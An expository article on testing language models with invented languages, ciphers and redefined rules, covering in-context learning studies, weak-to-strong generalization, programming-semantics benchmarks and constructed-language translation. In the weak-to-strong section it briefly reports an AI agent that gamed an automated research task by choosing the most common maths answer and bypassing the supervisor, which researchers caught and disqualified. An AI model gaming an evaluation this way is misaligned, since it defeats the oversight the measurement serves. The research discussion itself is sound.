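# Invented languages, ciphers and fictional rules for testing language models without help from pretraining

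## Why an experiment would need meanings that pretraining cannot supply

A large language model first learns to predict how a passage continues by training on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. That text covers much of what anyone might ask about, so a correct answer may come from what an experimenter has just taught the model or from what it learned in pretraining. Experimenters can separate the two by stating a task in an invented language, a cipher or fictional rules, so that the model can get the meaning only from the teaching material.

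Suppose a prompt explains that the ending *-let* means small and the ending *-s* means more than one, gives *piglet* and *cats* as examples, and asks for the word for several small books. A model will answer *booklets*. Because that is an ordinary English word, the model would almost certainly give the same answer without the explanation, so the answer is no evidence that the explanation had any effect.

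*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets much the same task in made-up words. In one prompt, *-or* means big, *-il* small, *-um* one and *-nak* many. The prompt shows each ending alone on an invented word, then three of the four combinations of size and number, such as *zud-or-um* for one big zud. The model must then produce the word for many big wugs, *wug-or-nak*. The word *wug* comes from Jean Berko's 1958 test of children's grammar and is hardly new to a model, but the task tests whether the model can combine the endings. Words, endings and meanings all change from prompt to prompt, so a model cannot rely on a fixed link between an ending and its meaning.

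The design also makes one wrong answer informative, because a model that copies the closest example will write *wug-or-um*. Of the 17 models that Yang and colleagues compared, six gave the copied form at least 70% of the two candidates' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell between. Size did not determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh as large, applied the definitions. Both would presumably have answered correctly if the question had been about booklets.

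Familiar words can also make a model look more capable than it is in subtler ways. English speakers avoid "the asleep child" and say "the child who is asleep", and they treat other adjectives of this type the same way. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models follow this pattern with adjectives they have seen before but fail to extend it to invented ones. The paper acknowledges a possible confound, since people recognise the invented adjectives as members of the class and models may not. Even so, a test that used only real adjectives would have suggested that the models had learned a general pattern, when they did not apply it to new words.

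### Where a model's knowledge comes from

Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights again. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, and the model has to learn the task from instructions or worked examples in the prompt.

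A pretraining prior is an expectation about words, facts, rules or tasks that a model acquires in pretraining and brings to a new problem. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) shows such a prior in models that handle both pictures and text. After learning an invented name for an object, the models used it most when the object was novel and least when the object already had an ordinary name. GPT-4o Mini favoured the ordinary name especially strongly. Priors can also make a model misread instructions. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) give the example of an Indian English speaker who writes "please revert" to mean "please reply", while the model's coding data associates "revert" with undoing a change.

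An experimenter can gauge how much the priors supply by running a no-context control, which asks the same questions again without the teaching material. A model would still answer the booklets question correctly, so that question is useless as a test of teaching. The wug question has no answer without its definitions and examples.

Made-up systems have a practical advantage as well. Whoever designs the system settles the intended rule, meaning the rule the experimenter wants followed, and can write a program that applies it. Correct answers then come from the program, with no human or model to judge them, which is what computable ground truth means. For Yang and colleagues' task the program is one line. Write *s* for the stem, *u* for the size, *v* for the number, φ for the table of endings in that prompt, and ∥ for joining strings end to end:

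f(s, u, v) = s ∥ φ(u) ∥ φ(v)

Drawing a new φ gives a new question, and the formula marks it.

### Task retrieval and task learning

One experiment did much to raise the suspicion that in-context learning might be mostly recall. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 labelled examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, and then replaced the labels with random ones. They tested six models, each with two methods of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered several models' scores by 3 to 16 points.

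Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks at test time, if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels in the examples. The examples indicated which task the model faced, and the ability to do it came from pretraining. They allowed that the models did learn in a looser sense, which includes adapting to a format and a set of labels. They also noted that the averages hid exceptions, such as a financial dataset on which one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 14 points, and that artificial tasks might depend more on correct labels than the tasks they tested, which all used real natural language.

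Random labels show what a model can do when the examples contain no usable rule, but not whether it would have learned a rule if there had been one. To find out, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested abstract labels as well as correct and random ones. An arbitrary number, letter or symbol stood for each class, and the prompt did not mention the task. Even digits had prior associations, such as 0 with "negative", so the researchers drew a new assignment of symbols for every prompt.

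From this comparison comes the distinction on which much of the later work rests. Task retrieval, which Pan and colleagues called task recognition, is recognising a task already met in pretraining and answering from that memory. Task learning is working out, from the material supplied, a rule or mapping that pretraining did not contain. Their formal criterion turns on pairing. A model that only retrieves will make the same prediction *y* for a test input *x* whether it sees the examples as pairs or sees the inputs and the labels as two separate heaps:

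p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Across 16 classification datasets and three families of models (GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT), accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, but it was still well above chance. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, beat chance by around 10 points. Accuracy with abstract labels, which are arbitrary symbols, started lower and rose with both model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to do as well with abstract labels as with the correct words.

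Those models are now several generations old, and the sizes at which task learning appeared in them are a poor guide to current systems. Later work has also found task learning in small models. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) swapped labels consistently, so that "hate" always meant "non-hate". Unlike random labels, these gave the models a rule to learn. All the models in the study, including two with about 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, learned the swapped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the supplied text. The distinction has held up better than the size thresholds, and *Beyond Prediction* (2026) still uses it as a starting point.

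Abstract labels do not fully prevent retrieval. The inputs remain readable, so a model can recognise film reviews and then only needs to work out which symbol means "positive". Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *ICL CIPHERS* by disguising the inputs. Pan and colleagues raised a deeper doubt about their own result, that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern in the examples to a concept it already has. Task learning would then be an advanced form of recognition.

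The theory in Tong and colleagues' paper helps show how far that doubt extends. They treat the model as holding a stock of tasks, each with some probability from pretraining, and treat the examples as evidence about which one applies. If a task is in the stock and is given with an instruction that pretraining paired with it, the model's error after a sufficiently large number *N* of examples is at most βe^(−αN) plus a fixed approximation error, where α is larger the more easily the examples distinguish the task from its nearest rival. No number of examples can identify a task whose probability is zero, but a model may still carry out such a task if the task breaks down into steps that pretraining covered.

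The wug task seems to break down into looking up one ending, looking up another and joining the strings. Made-up words therefore prevent the model from recalling the answer, but it can still use operations familiar from pretraining. It is hard to see how an experiment could remove those operations too and still set a task that the model could learn.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Whether a model is retrieving or learning matters for safety when its teacher is less capable than it is. Developers now steer models largely by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) simulates a situation where people can no longer do this, using a small model in place of the human.

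Their procedure starts by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels, which makes it the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. A much larger pretrained model, the strong student, trains on those imperfect labels. Finally, the experimenters fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling that the student could have reached. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

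PGR = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's accuracy)

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

Simple fine-tuning of GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half the performance gap between the two models on 22 language-classification tasks. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Simple fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer.

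The student would not obviously beat its supervisor, since training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so the weak labels need only draw out what it knows. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) have since given this view theoretical support.

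The same explanation leads to a caveat that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Their student's pretraining data included a lot of text in which people perform these tasks. One dataset consists of simple science questions, and they thought it highly likely that similar questions occur in the pretraining data. In a separate check, the largest models did about as well on many tasks when prompted with five correct examples as they did after fine-tuning, so the knowledge was already easy to elicit. If a future model has abilities beyond any human's, its training text will contain no demonstrations of them, so they might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues accept that their results could be too optimistic for this reason.

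A high PGR is thus ambiguous. The student may have inferred what the supervisor's flawed labels were meant to convey, or it may have already learned the task in pretraining and used the labels mostly to identify it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand. One of the agents' two leading methods relied heavily on the student's own predictions before any training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plainer account of the same project, reports that this method recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where the untrained predictions were much weaker. Another agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem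 was usually right and had the student choose it, bypassing the supervisor. The researchers caught that entry and disqualified it. A student that gets the right answers from pretraining also bypasses the supervisor, but it leaves no suspicious code for researchers to find.

Burns and colleagues offered a partial answer from computer vision. Their supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly classified 56.6% of test images from the ImageNet collection. The students were networks trained with DINO, a method that uses images without category labels. They froze each DINO network, trained a linear classifier on its internal representations using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested the result on 10,000 more. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, so it recovered 4.1 of a possible 7.1 points, or about 58% of the gap. The larger one reached 64.2%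 against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 41.5% of the gap.

Neither student had seen a classification label in pretraining, which rules out the most direct form of leakage, remembering the answers. But both had seen a great many pictures, and a network that has learned to represent pictures well may already separate dogs from lorries before anyone names the groups. Burns and colleagues describe the knowledge as latent. Their result shows that weak labels can draw out a distinction that nobody had labelled for the student. It does not show what happens when the intended rule follows no distinction that pretraining would have produced.

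### Languages, ciphers and rules made for the purpose

An experimenter cannot remove the labels from ordinary text, as DINO does with images, because questions and their answers appear together in it. For language models, the usual remedy is to state the task in unfamiliar terms, such as an invented language or a cipher.

An invented language has its own vocabulary and usually its own grammar, which the experimenter teaches through a description, a dictionary or translated sentences. The words of an a priori language are not based on any natural language. An a posteriori language adapts existing words, so a model can recognise more of it from pretraining. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described fictional languages in plain English, gave no sample of the output, and chose features so unusual that familiar patterns of text often made the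 right answer less likely. In their initial results, each rule was clearly followed by at least one model.

A cipher replaces the letters or words of an existing text according to a table. In a bijective cipher, each symbol has its own replacement, so a model that works out the table can recover the original text and use everything it already knows about the language.

A fictional rule system uses ordinary words but changes the rules that apply to them. It might be a board game that nobody has played, or the customs code of an imaginary port where the duty depends on the colour of the ship, with a program to compute the correct ruling in each case. The words keep their usual associations, so a model trained on text about real customs duties may treat the cargo as relevant.

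## Choosing whether to remove a prior or contradict it

Replacing an English word with an invented one stops a model from using what it knows about that word, but the model may still recognise the sentence, the facts behind it or the kind of question. Experimenters have to decide which of these priors would spoil the test. They can remove a prior by using a symbol that means nothing to the model, or contradict it by giving a familiar symbol a new meaning.

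### Five layers of prior knowledge

Pretraining can help with a task at five layers: word meanings, grammar, facts about the world, the format of the task and general problem-solving methods. The table removes these layers one at a time from the question "Which is heavier, a stone or a feather?", and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Prior removed | What the model sees | What pretraining can still supply |
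|---|---|---|
| None | "Which is heavier, a stone or a feather?" | The answer |
| Word meanings | "Which is grend, a mib or a tolk?", with a glossary: *mib* is stone, *tolk* is feather, *grend* is heavier | English sentence structure, and the fact that stones outweigh feathers |
| Grammar | "Mib tolk grend-ka", with rules for word order and for the question ending *-ka* | The fact about stones and feathers |
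| World facts | The same question, but *mib* and *tolk* now name invented objects that weigh 3 and 7 units | The expectation that a comparison question wants one of the two names as its answer |
| Task format | The same question, with a rule that the reply repeats the heavier object's name once per unit of difference: *tolk tolk tolk tolk* | Looking things up, subtracting, repeating a word |

Replacing only the words still lets the model use what it learned in pretraining. If a question about the weight of stones is written in invented words, the model needs the glossary only to translate the question back into English, and can then answer from what it already knows about stones. A no-context control would miss this. Without the glossary the model can only guess, so the control would suggest that the teaching supplies the answer. The question is a fair test of whether the model can use a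 glossary, but not of whether it can learn anything about weight.

No further row could remove the general methods, because a pretrained model reads the glossary and the rules with abilities that came from pretraining. Models learn even how to apply a definition in training. When Yang and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents that defined word endings and then asked about them, the models went from preferring to copy the closest example on the wug task to preferring to apply the definitions.

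The alternative is a model with no pretraining. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only about 180,000 parameters. It learned from scratch to carry out chains of two operations on 6-bit numbers, such as AND followed by a shift, and was then tested on a pair missing from its training. Replacing the operators' symbols with arbitrary letters left accuracy about the same on three of the four pairs the paper analyses in detail. On the fourth it rose by 10.6 points, which the paper attributes to variation between training runs. Every symbol was new to this network, so arbitrary letters were no handicap. Such a network has no priors, but it provides little evidence about how a large pretrained model learns.

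### No meaning or a new meaning

If the experimenter keeps the English question about the stone and the feather but announces that "heavier" now means lighter, the correct answer becomes "a feather". A model that answers "a stone" may have failed to learn the definition, or may have learned it and then fallen back on the usual meaning. The invented word *grend* has no usual meaning to fall back on, so a wrong answer points to a failure to learn or apply the definition. Both words therefore test learning, but the redefined one also tests whether the model can set aside what it knows.

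Two studies from 2023 made this kind of conflict a common test. Jerry Wei and colleagues flipped the labels in prompts, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative", and found that large models could follow the flipped labels while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed an assumption behind a familiar task, for instance by asking for addition in base 9. Models showed some ability on these counterfactual tasks but did consistently worse than on the standard versions.

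A redefinition can also lose its effect later in the prompt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one ordinary word as another, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words. After being told to read "letter" as "mouse", for example, the model had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

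They then put a single sentence between the instruction and the question, without comment. "The mouse eats crumbs" turned the model's preference back from "letter" to "mouse". "The letter eats crumbs", which fits the instruction, changed almost nothing. When the instruction instead told the model to read "mouse" as "letter", that same sentence reversed its effect. Without any instruction, the added sentences hardly mattered.

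This result comes from one fairly small model that only had to choose between two words, but it suggests a practical problem for anyone who redefines common words. A long prompt will probably use some of them in the old sense by accident, and the model may treat that as a correction of the new definition.

### The same programs with swapped and unfamiliar symbols

The most detailed comparison of the two designs uses computer programs. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, built a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench around C*, a small language that resembles C. The prompt gives the model a program and a set of formal rules that define what every symbol does. Leaving out a part that keeps track of loops, the rule for adding two numbers is:

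⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃, where v₃ = v₁ + v₂

Here σ is the program's state, meaning the current value of each variable, and the arrow stands for one step of execution.

In the condition called KeywordSwap, the program's text stays the same but operators trade meanings. Plus means minus, so the rule above ends in v₃ = v₁ − v₂. Multiplication trades places with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". In KeywordObf, characters from Caucasian Albanian, a rare medieval script, replace all the operators and keywords, including the assignment sign and *while*. The rules define each character, and the program behaves as it did before. (Rare characters can also split into several tokens and make the program longer for the model.)

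One of the benchmark's programs adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8. Condensed, and with clearer variable names, it reads:

```
int i; int first; int last; int sum;
first = 3; last = 8; i = first;
while (i <= last) {
    if ((i % 2) == 0) { sum = (sum + i); } else { };
    i = (i + 1);
};
```

Declaring a variable sets it to 0. Under the ordinary rules, the loop runs for each value of *i* from 3 to 8 and adds 4, 6 and 8. It ends with *sum* at 18 and *i* at 9.

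Under KeywordSwap, `<=` means "greater than or equal to". Since 3 is not at least 8, the loop never runs, *sum* stays at 0 and *i* stays at 3. A model that falls back on ordinary C will answer 18 for *sum* and 9 for *i*. If it remembers only that plus means minus, it will count *i* down from 3, always below 8, and conclude that the program never ends. The wrong answer therefore suggests which meanings the model failed to replace.

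Under KeywordObf, the line `i = (i + 1)` might become `i ◆ (i ★ 1)`, where ◆ replaces `=` and ★ replaces `+`. The model has to look up both characters, along with those for the loop and the tests. If it does so correctly, it gets 18 and 9, the same answer as in ordinary C. A model that recognises the program as C with its symbols replaced can therefore use what it knows about C, whereas under KeywordSwap that knowledge leads it to the wrong answer.

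Thimmaiah and colleagues tested 11 models and computed the correct answers by running the programs under each set of rules. They first checked that the models could read the notation by asking them to match rules to plain-English descriptions. Most models scored close to 100% whichever meanings the symbols had, so a failure to understand individual rules is unlikely to explain their later results.

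The main task was to predict the final value of every variable. The table gives the percentage of 162 short programs for which each model got all the values right. K and S are two styles of rule. K has 36 fairly broad rules, while S has 78 that each cover a smaller step. The first four models reasoned step by step because they were prompted to, and the other seven do so by design.

| Model | No rules, ordinary symbols | K: ordinary | K: swapped | K: unfamiliar | S: ordinary | S: swapped | S: unfamiliar |
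|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73 | 70 | 2 | 48 | 68 | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81 | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | 65 | 81 | 2 | 40 | 58 | 2 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 80 | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
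| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Swapped symbols were harder than unfamiliar ones in every case, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with swapped symbols under K. Under S, eight of the 11 models scored below 10% with swapped symbols and between 27% and 86% with unfamiliar ones. The style of the rules also mattered, at least for QwQ 32B, which got 71% of the swapped programs right under K and only 7% under S.

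The column without rules is a no-context control for the ordinary programs. GPT-5 mini got every program right without seeing any rules, so its near-perfect scores with ordinary symbols are no evidence that it used the rules when they were provided. Only the altered conditions test whether it uses them.

Step-by-step reasoning helped with unfamiliar symbols but not with swapped ones. When the first four models in the table answered directly, they scored 8% to 19% with unfamiliar symbols and 4% to 6% with swapped ones. With reasoning, they scored 27% to 56% with unfamiliar symbols but still only 2% to 8% with swapped ones. Perhaps each written step is another chance for the model to revert to a symbol's usual meaning.

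The conflict seems to have little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro until the programs get longer. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a fuzzer, a tool that generates random valid code, to produce programs with a median length of 794 lines. On these, Gemini scored 69% under K with ordinary symbols, 49% with unfamiliar ones and 26% with swapped ones. GPT-5 mini scored 51%, 23% and 14%.

In another task, the models had to list, in order, the rules that apply to a single statement, without keeping track of changing values. Neither swapped nor unfamiliar symbols were consistently harder than the other. Under K, o3-mini scored 93% with ordinary symbols, 65% with swapped ones and 84% with unfamiliar ones. QwQ 32B scored 92%, 85% and 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99%, 98% and 90%. Under S, GPT-5 mini scored 80% with ordinary symbols and 81% with both swapped and unfamiliar ones.

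In the remaining task, models had to write a full trace of each short program, with every rule and every intermediate state. Only four models got any traces right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Under K, it scored 25% in all three conditions, and under S, it scored 32% with ordinary symbols and 35% in each altered condition. Under K, o3-mini fell from 19% with ordinary symbols to 13% with unfamiliar ones and 3% with swapped ones. Scores this low make it hard to measure the effect of changing the symbols.

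All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the size of these gaps may well have changed.

The order of difficulty also depends on the task. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) used the same language but asked only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it would break. On short programs, the median loss was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 with unfamiliar ones. Yet two of the three strongest models did worse with the swapped symbols. One of them, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, scored 99% with ordinary symbols under K, 98% with unfamiliar ones and 77% with swapped ones.

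The make-up of the test probably explains part of this, because a redefinition only tests a model on items where the old and new meanings give different answers. The test contains equal numbers of valid programs and each of five kinds of error, and only one of those errors, division by zero, depends directly on a symbol that KeywordSwap redefines. A *break* outside a loop, for example, looks the same under KeywordSwap. A model that ignored the new meanings might therefore get about five-sixths of the items right, or 83%, and the three strongest models scored between 71% and 81%. Unfamiliar symbols are harder to ignore because they also replace *break* and *continue*.

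### When the taught rule should not apply

The prompts in PLSemanticsBench tell the model to use only the rules supplied, so the model is right to follow them. Other prompts may contain a rule that is false or that belongs to a different situation. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether models apply a rule only where it belongs. Their benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt presents a false theory with worked examples that follow it, then asks a question about the real world.

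In one case, the writer of the prompt claims that every moving object has a "motion force" equal to its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. Three examples apply this formula. The question is then about a real object of 4 kg whose velocity changes from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds, and the model has to give its actual average net force. The two candidate answers are:

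- by the theory, 4 × 18 / 3 = 24 newtons
- by ordinary physics, which uses the change in velocity, 4 × (18 − 12) / 3 = 8 newtons

Li and colleagues count 8 as correct. A model that answers 24 has learned the rule from the examples and applied it where it does not hold.

Their main measure is the Reality Rate, the share of real-world answers among all the answers that match one of the two candidates:

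Reality Rate = N(real) / (N(real) + N(theory))

Of six recent models, only GPT-5.6 Sol scored above half, at 55.1%. Kimi K3 scored 44.8%, Qwen3.8-Max 42.4%, GLM-5.3 40.7%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 37.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. In a separate test on base models from the Qwen3 family, removing the worked examples raised the Reality Rate by 29.8 points on average, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by only 7.5.

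Qwen3 models that were better at in-context learning did not have higher Reality Rates. From the smallest model in the comparison to the largest, accuracy on a standard test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Symbol tuning can widen this gap. This 2023 method fine-tunes a model on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols, so that it has to rely on the examples. It raised Qwen3-14B's in-context learning score to 77.2% but cut its Reality Rate to 8.3%. The effect was similar on Qwen3-8B but very small on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

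However, the two abilities can improve together. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of prompts that shared a question, but the rule in the examples applied in only one of them. This raised Qwen3-14B's Reality Rate to 36.9% and its in-context learning score to 78.4%. On Qwen3-4B, only the in-context learning score improved.

Answering 24 newtons is arguably not always a mistake. The prompt's writer never says that the theory is false, and claims that it applies to actual physical objects. The prompt also defines "motion force" as an object's "actual average net force", the phrase used in the question. A model could reasonably adopt this definition for the exercise, much as it should accept that plus means minus in PLSemanticsBench. A model that answers from habit, without ever working out the theory, also gets full credit on this measure. A high Reality Rate therefore doesn't prove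 that a model judges scope well, though a very low one does suggest that it follows examples with little regard for where they apply.

Experimenters should treat a rule's scope as part of the rule. If the prompt does not make clear where the rule applies, a model may give the "wrong" answer because it has understood the situation differently.

### Deciding between the two designs

The choice depends on what the experimenter wants to learn from a failure. To test whether a model can work out something new, it is better to use symbols with no prior meaning and to check whether any of the five layers could still supply the answer. KeywordObf, for example, hides the meanings of symbols but keeps the structure of C, so it can test whether a model can use supplied definitions but not whether the model can learn an unfamiliar kind of program.

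Redefined symbols test whether a model will follow instructions that go against habit. Models can face this conflict in real work, because Python and several other languages let programmers redefine the plus sign. Altering real-world facts, as the benchmark CL-bench does, creates a similar conflict. Every item needs different answers under the old and new meanings, and the experimenter should count answers that follow the old meaning separately from other errors.

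If a study can do both, the most informative design runs the same items with ordinary, invented and redefined symbols. If a model does well with ordinary and invented symbols but answers according to the old meanings when symbols are redefined, it can evidently do the task and learn new definitions, so it most likely has trouble ignoring the old ones. If it also fails with invented symbols, it may not have been taught the definitions well enough, or the rule may be too hard to apply.

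Invented symbols are usually the better starting point for an experiment with a weak supervisor. If a strong student does badly with redefined symbols, it might have failed to infer the intended rule from the flawed labels, or it might have inferred the rule and then gone back to the familiar meaning. An advantage of redefined symbols is that the student cannot get an item right by relying on the symbol's old meaning, provided the old and new answers differ.

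## Building an invented language

An invented language can replace both the words and the grammar that a model learned in pretraining. The experimenter chooses its sounds first, then its vocabulary, word endings and word order, and finally writes a program that produces sentences with their translations. At any of these steps, the language can come to resemble English or another language in the pretraining data, and each resemblance lets the model guess from what it has already learned.

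### From sounds to sentences

A small language needs few sounds. Suppose it has eight consonants (p, t, k, m, n, s, l, v) and four vowels (a, e, i, u), and that every word follows the pattern consonant, vowel, consonant, consonant, vowel, as in *temlu*. This allows 8 × 4 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 8,192 words. An experiment needs far fewer, so a program can generate words at random and discard any that appear in the dictionary of a real language. Shorter patterns match real words more often. With only one consonant in the middle, the program could generate *kala*, which is Finnish for fish.

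The program should also assign meanings at random, because people tend to match sound to sense. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who built a language called Camlang to test models, mention in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* that they sometimes chose vowels like the "ee" in "needle" for sharp objects. A model may be able to guess some of these meanings from the sound.

Twelve words are enough for an example:

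| Type | Words |
|---|---|
| Nouns | *temlu* child, *vakpi* dog, *nulke* bird, *musvi* horse, *sitme* stone, *pilsu* basket |
| Verbs | *lutpe* see, *kesni* carry, *tanvu* follow |
| Adjectives | *pelki* small, *vumsa* old, *nipta* red |

All the words have the same shape, so a word's form does not show whether it is a noun or a verb. The ending *-k* makes a noun plural, as in *temluk* ("children"). Since every stem ends in a vowel, a final *k* can only be the plural ending.

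Larger languages also need rules for making new words out of old ones. In Camlang, the ending *-ma* turns the verb *cak* ("to work") into the noun *cakma* ("work"). Rules like this can end up copying English. Camlang's word for a computer, *pusóruk*, joins "compute" to a marker for the person or thing that does the action, as English does with "-er".

In the example language, the verb comes first, then the subject, then the object, and an adjective follows its noun:

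```
tanvu   vakpi-k    vumsa   temlu
follow  dog-PLURAL old     child
```

This means "The old dogs follow the child". The program that produces such sentences should start from a meaning and not from an English sentence. It picks a verb, a subject and an object, gives each noun a number and perhaps an adjective, and then writes the result out once in each language. For the invented language, the main part is short:

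```
def phrase(noun, plural, adjective):
    words = [stem[noun] + ("k" if plural else "")]
    if adjective:
        words.append(stem[adjective])
    return words

def sentence(verb, subject, obj):
    return " ".join([stem[verb]] + phrase(*subject) + phrase(*obj))
```

There are 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 possible noun phrases (six nouns, two numbers, and three adjectives or none), which makes 3 × 48 × 48 = 6,912 sentences. The program can list them all and check that no sentence appears twice in either language. English is more likely to cause problems. "Sheep" has the same singular and plural, so it cannot be one of the nouns, and every English sentence has to use "the" and the present tense. Each sentence then has exactly one correct translation, and the program can mark answers by comparing text.

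The program should also produce "The stone carries the horse" as often as "The horse carries the stone". If it produced only sensible sentences, a model could often use plausibility to tell the subject from the object.

### The same words with English grammar

Relexification replaces the words of an existing language but keeps its grammar. With English grammar, the sentence about the dogs becomes *vumsa vakpik tanvu temlu*.

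Suppose a model has the list of twelve words but no grammar rules. If it looks up each word of the relexified sentence, it gets "old dog-k follow child". This is nearly English, and the model only has to guess that *-k*, which goes where English puts *-s*, marks the plural. In the verb-first version it gets "follow dog-k old child", and it cannot tell who follows whom, or whether the dogs or the child are old. That leaves four possible readings, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time even if the model had worked out the plural.

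A real model would probably do better than that. Welsh and Arabic also put the verb first, the subject second and adjectives after nouns, and a model trained on text about such languages may try their pattern before any other. The experimenter can move the object in front of the subject with one small change to the program. A model that assumes the more common order will then swap the dogs and the child, an error the experimenter can spot.

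A relexified language can still test whether a model learns vocabulary, but it is a weak test of whether the model learns grammar, because it keeps the grammar of a real language. The same is true of languages that researchers make by encrypting Latin or French.

### Languages that models have already met

Using an existing invented language would save a lot of work, because Esperanto, Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya all have dictionaries, grammars and plenty of text. In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) measured how well models already know such languages. They collected about 322,000 dictionary entries and over 21 million sentence pairs, each matching English with one of 21 invented languages, nearly always Esperanto. They then asked 12 models to translate in both directions.

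Five of the languages are a priori: Klingon, Quenya, Sindarin, Kotava and Láadan. The other 16 are a posteriori, though some are easier to recognise than others. In Interlingua, "free and equal in dignity" is *libere e equal in dignitate*, which many English speakers could work out, while in Kotava it is *nuyaf is miltaf gu bagaliuca*.

Jeong and colleagues scored translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters and words a translation shares with a reference. The ten open-weight models averaged 14.5 on a priori languages and 35.2 on a posteriori ones when translating into English, and 9.2 and 21.3 when translating from English.

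Part of that gap could come from the scoring. A model that simply copies *dignitate* already shares most of its letters with "dignity". Jeong and colleagues therefore worked out what copying the source sentence would score and subtracted it:

| Models and direction | A priori, above copying | A posteriori, above copying |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, into English | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Open-weight, from English | −1.8 | 5.9 |
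| Proprietary, into English | 31.1 | 33.8 |
| Proprietary, from English | 15.6 | 22.6 |

The open-weight models did much better when the words looked familiar. For the two proprietary models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, familiar words made little difference to translation into English. They had evidently learned the a priori languages. Both gave the reference answer, *laDtaH be'*, when asked to translate "A woman is reading" into Klingon. None of the open-weight models did, and some instead gave well-known Klingon expressions such as *nuqneH*, a greeting.

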